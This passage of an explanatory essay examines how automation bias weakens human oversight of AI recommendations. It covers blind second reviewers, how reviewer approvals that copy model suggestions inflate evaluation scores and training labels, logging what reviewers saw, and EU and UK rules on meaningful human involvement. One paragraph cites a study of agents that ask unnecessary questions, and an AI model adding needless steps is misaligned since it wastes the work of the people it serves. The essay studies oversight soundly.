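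### Asking a second person

The program could instead send a random sample of answered questions to a second developer. She gets the same options and evidence, but sees neither the recommendation nor the first developer's answer. The program then compares both answers with the recommendation. If she disagrees with the recommendation in 44% of cases and the first developer disagrees in 22%, the estimate of α is again 0.5, provided the two are equally good at the task.

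This doesn't interrupt the first developer, and she can't try harder on the sampled questions because she doesn't know which they are. It also identifies specific answers to examine, such as one where she approved A and the second developer chose B. A single disagreement proves little, though, because two careful people also disagree fairly often.

Many organisations have a second person check important decisions, which auditors call the four-eyes principle. EDPS distinguishes checking in sequence, where the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it, from checking in parallel, where neither knows what the other decided. Parallel checking is better for measuring whether answers still carry information, but it isn't enough on its own, because two people who see the same recommendation may both copy it, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

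The bigger difficulty is finding a suitable second person. Another developer may never have heard of the delivery company that reads the address field, and there may be nobody else who knows how much downtime the shop's owner would accept. When the question is one of preference, a blind second answer may only show how two people's preferences differ.

### When approvals become training data

Companies can reuse an overseer's answers after the decision, either to train a model or as the correct answers when testing one. If the overseer's answers partly copy the model's recommendations, the model is then trained on or tested against its own output to that extent.

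In the earlier model, suppose the AI is right 60% of the time and people are right 80% of the time. People who haven't seen the AI's recommendations agree with it in 56% of cases. If they see the recommendations and approve half of them automatically, they agree in 78%. Anyone who treats their answers as correct will then conclude that the AI is 78% accurate instead of 60%.

Now suppose a company tests a new model on the same cases. The new model is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the old model's. The labels are right 70% of the time, so the new model agrees with them in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. The company would keep the old model, which agrees with the labels in 78% of cases, although the new one is much better.

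Training on these labels would also preserve the old model's mistakes. In 24% of all cases, the old model is wrong and the label matches its answer, compared with 8% if people had answered without seeing the recommendation.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work concerned 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each quote contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Some worked without help. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, which were listed below the quote, listed with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Five people annotated each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

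Without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested. With the suggestions on screen, it chose 81% to 87%, depending on the display. So the suggestions led the majority to choose roughly 70% to 80% of the themes it would otherwise have left out. This isn't an estimate of α for one person, because persuading one or two of the five annotators can be enough to change the majority.

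The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. Those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. They felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

The models, by contrast, seemed to improve a lot, although neither had changed. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes that people chose or adds ones that they didn't. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people working unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, tested in the same way with its own suggestions, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

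The suggestions could also have changed the conclusions of a study based on these labels. Without suggestions, annotators labeled only four quotes as mentioning basing vaccine decisions on data, which made this the rarest personal motive. When annotators saw GPT-4's list, the number rose to 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

The suggestions may have improved the labels. The themes are open to interpretation, annotators who worked alone often disagreed, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. The experiment has no expert labels to test this, and the score would have risen whether people had corrected their own oversights or adopted the model's mistakes. Better agreement between annotators doesn't settle the question either. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes without help and on 28% to 38% with it, but we would expect that rise if they had all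 seen the same list.

The participants were also crowdworkers, and experts may be harder to sway. But the pathologists and radiologists in earlier experiments moved towards an AI's answers, so expertise is unlikely to remove the problem.

### Recording what people saw

The first step is for the system to log each answer with the options and their order, which one it marked as recommended, any explanation or confidence score, the default, and whether a person replied or a timer ran out. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether a person chose A independently, approved "A (Recommended)", or never replied.

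The company can then weight the answer by how much evidence it provides. In the earlier example with an α of 0.5, an approval raised a 60% belief in A only to 69%, so a training label of "69% likely to be right" is more accurate than "right", though most of that 69% is still the agent's own starting belief. An override should count for much more than an approval, and an answer chosen by a timer shouldn't count at all.

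Test scores need a different correction. If a is the measured agreement and b is the agreement without any recommendation on screen, then a = α + (1−α)b, which gives

b = (a − α) / (1 − α) = (0.78 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.56.

If α was estimated by randomly hiding the recommendation, the formula only returns the agreement rate on the hidden cases, which was already measured at 56%. In that case, it doesn't rescue the labels from people who saw the recommendation. It is simpler to test the model only on answers from people who hadn't seen its recommendation. Even those answers contain mistakes, so the model's 56% agreement with them differs from its accuracy, which is 60% in this example.

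Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) avoided the problem in *Human Interventions as Labels* by using a fixed rule that knew the right answer as the overseer. They studied agents that ask unnecessary questions, and used the overseer's interventions as labels to find where in a model the decision to ask takes place. People who judged the rule's verdicts blind agreed with it almost perfectly. Zavattari and colleagues suggest applying the method next to real logs of human interventions, where the labels would be only as independent as the people who gave them.

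### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to make human oversight possible. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able "to remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reproduces a late draft of the clause, which singles out systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions.

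Awareness is a modest goal, since teaching people about automation bias prevented only some of their errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

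The article also doesn't prescribe a test. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor could work through a checklist based on the article's wording, or researchers could watch overseers at work and count how often they detect and correctly override bad outputs. A provider could pass the checklist by describing automation bias in a manual, but only observing overseers would show whether anyone catches the errors.

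A technical standard on human oversight may go further. Europe's standards bodies are drafting it at the European Commission's request, and the German standards institute DIN published a version for comment in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" and another on keeping reviewers independent when they check biometric identifications. The comment period ended in October, but the wording can still change. Companies don't have to follow such standards, although doing so is usually the easiest way to show they comply with the Act.

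Data protection law instead starts with whether a human took part in the decision at all. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can't escape the restriction by having an employee rubber-stamp the result. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out the test that the ICO shares with the EU's authorities. Reviewers must actively check the recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and consider all the available data along with other factors.

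The UK has since written this idea into law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rule took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Ministers can define the phrase further, but the Act sets no numerical test.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess every decision before it takes effect, be able to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant facts. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, so measuring α on a random sample could show how well the reviews work but couldn't replace them. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human took part.

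The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to a recruitment case in which a manager receives candidates marked red, amber or green. She reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although she clicked the button herself and had been trained to review every score. Her overall rate of agreement with the tool doesn't matter, because each candidate is entitled to a real review or to the safeguards for automated decisions.

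None of these laws expressly requires an organisation to hide recommendations, plant errors or collect blind second answers. The ICO's older AI guidance comes closest to a duty to measure. The ICO describes analysing how often reviewers accept the AI's output, and why, as a key part of risk monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. Unlike an agreement rate, the results of a test that hides the recommendation in randomly chosen cases could demonstrate that reviewers assessed the cases.

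The EDPS checklist covers something close to all three measurements. It suggests periodically testing operators without the system's support, planting anomalies, and having more than one person independently review high-stakes decisions. But it is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and states that it is not a formal test of compliance.

The legal tests also differ from a test of whether the reviewer adds independent information. A reviewer who studies every file and then always defers to a more accurate AI could well satisfy the regulator, even though her approvals add no new information. The ICO recognises part of this problem in its older guidance, where it warns that a review may not be meaningful if the human can use only the same data as the AI.

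None of these rules cover the developer's choice between two migrations, because it is neither a high-risk use of AI nor a decision about a person. She and the company that makes the agent can decide whether to measure how much information her approvals carry.
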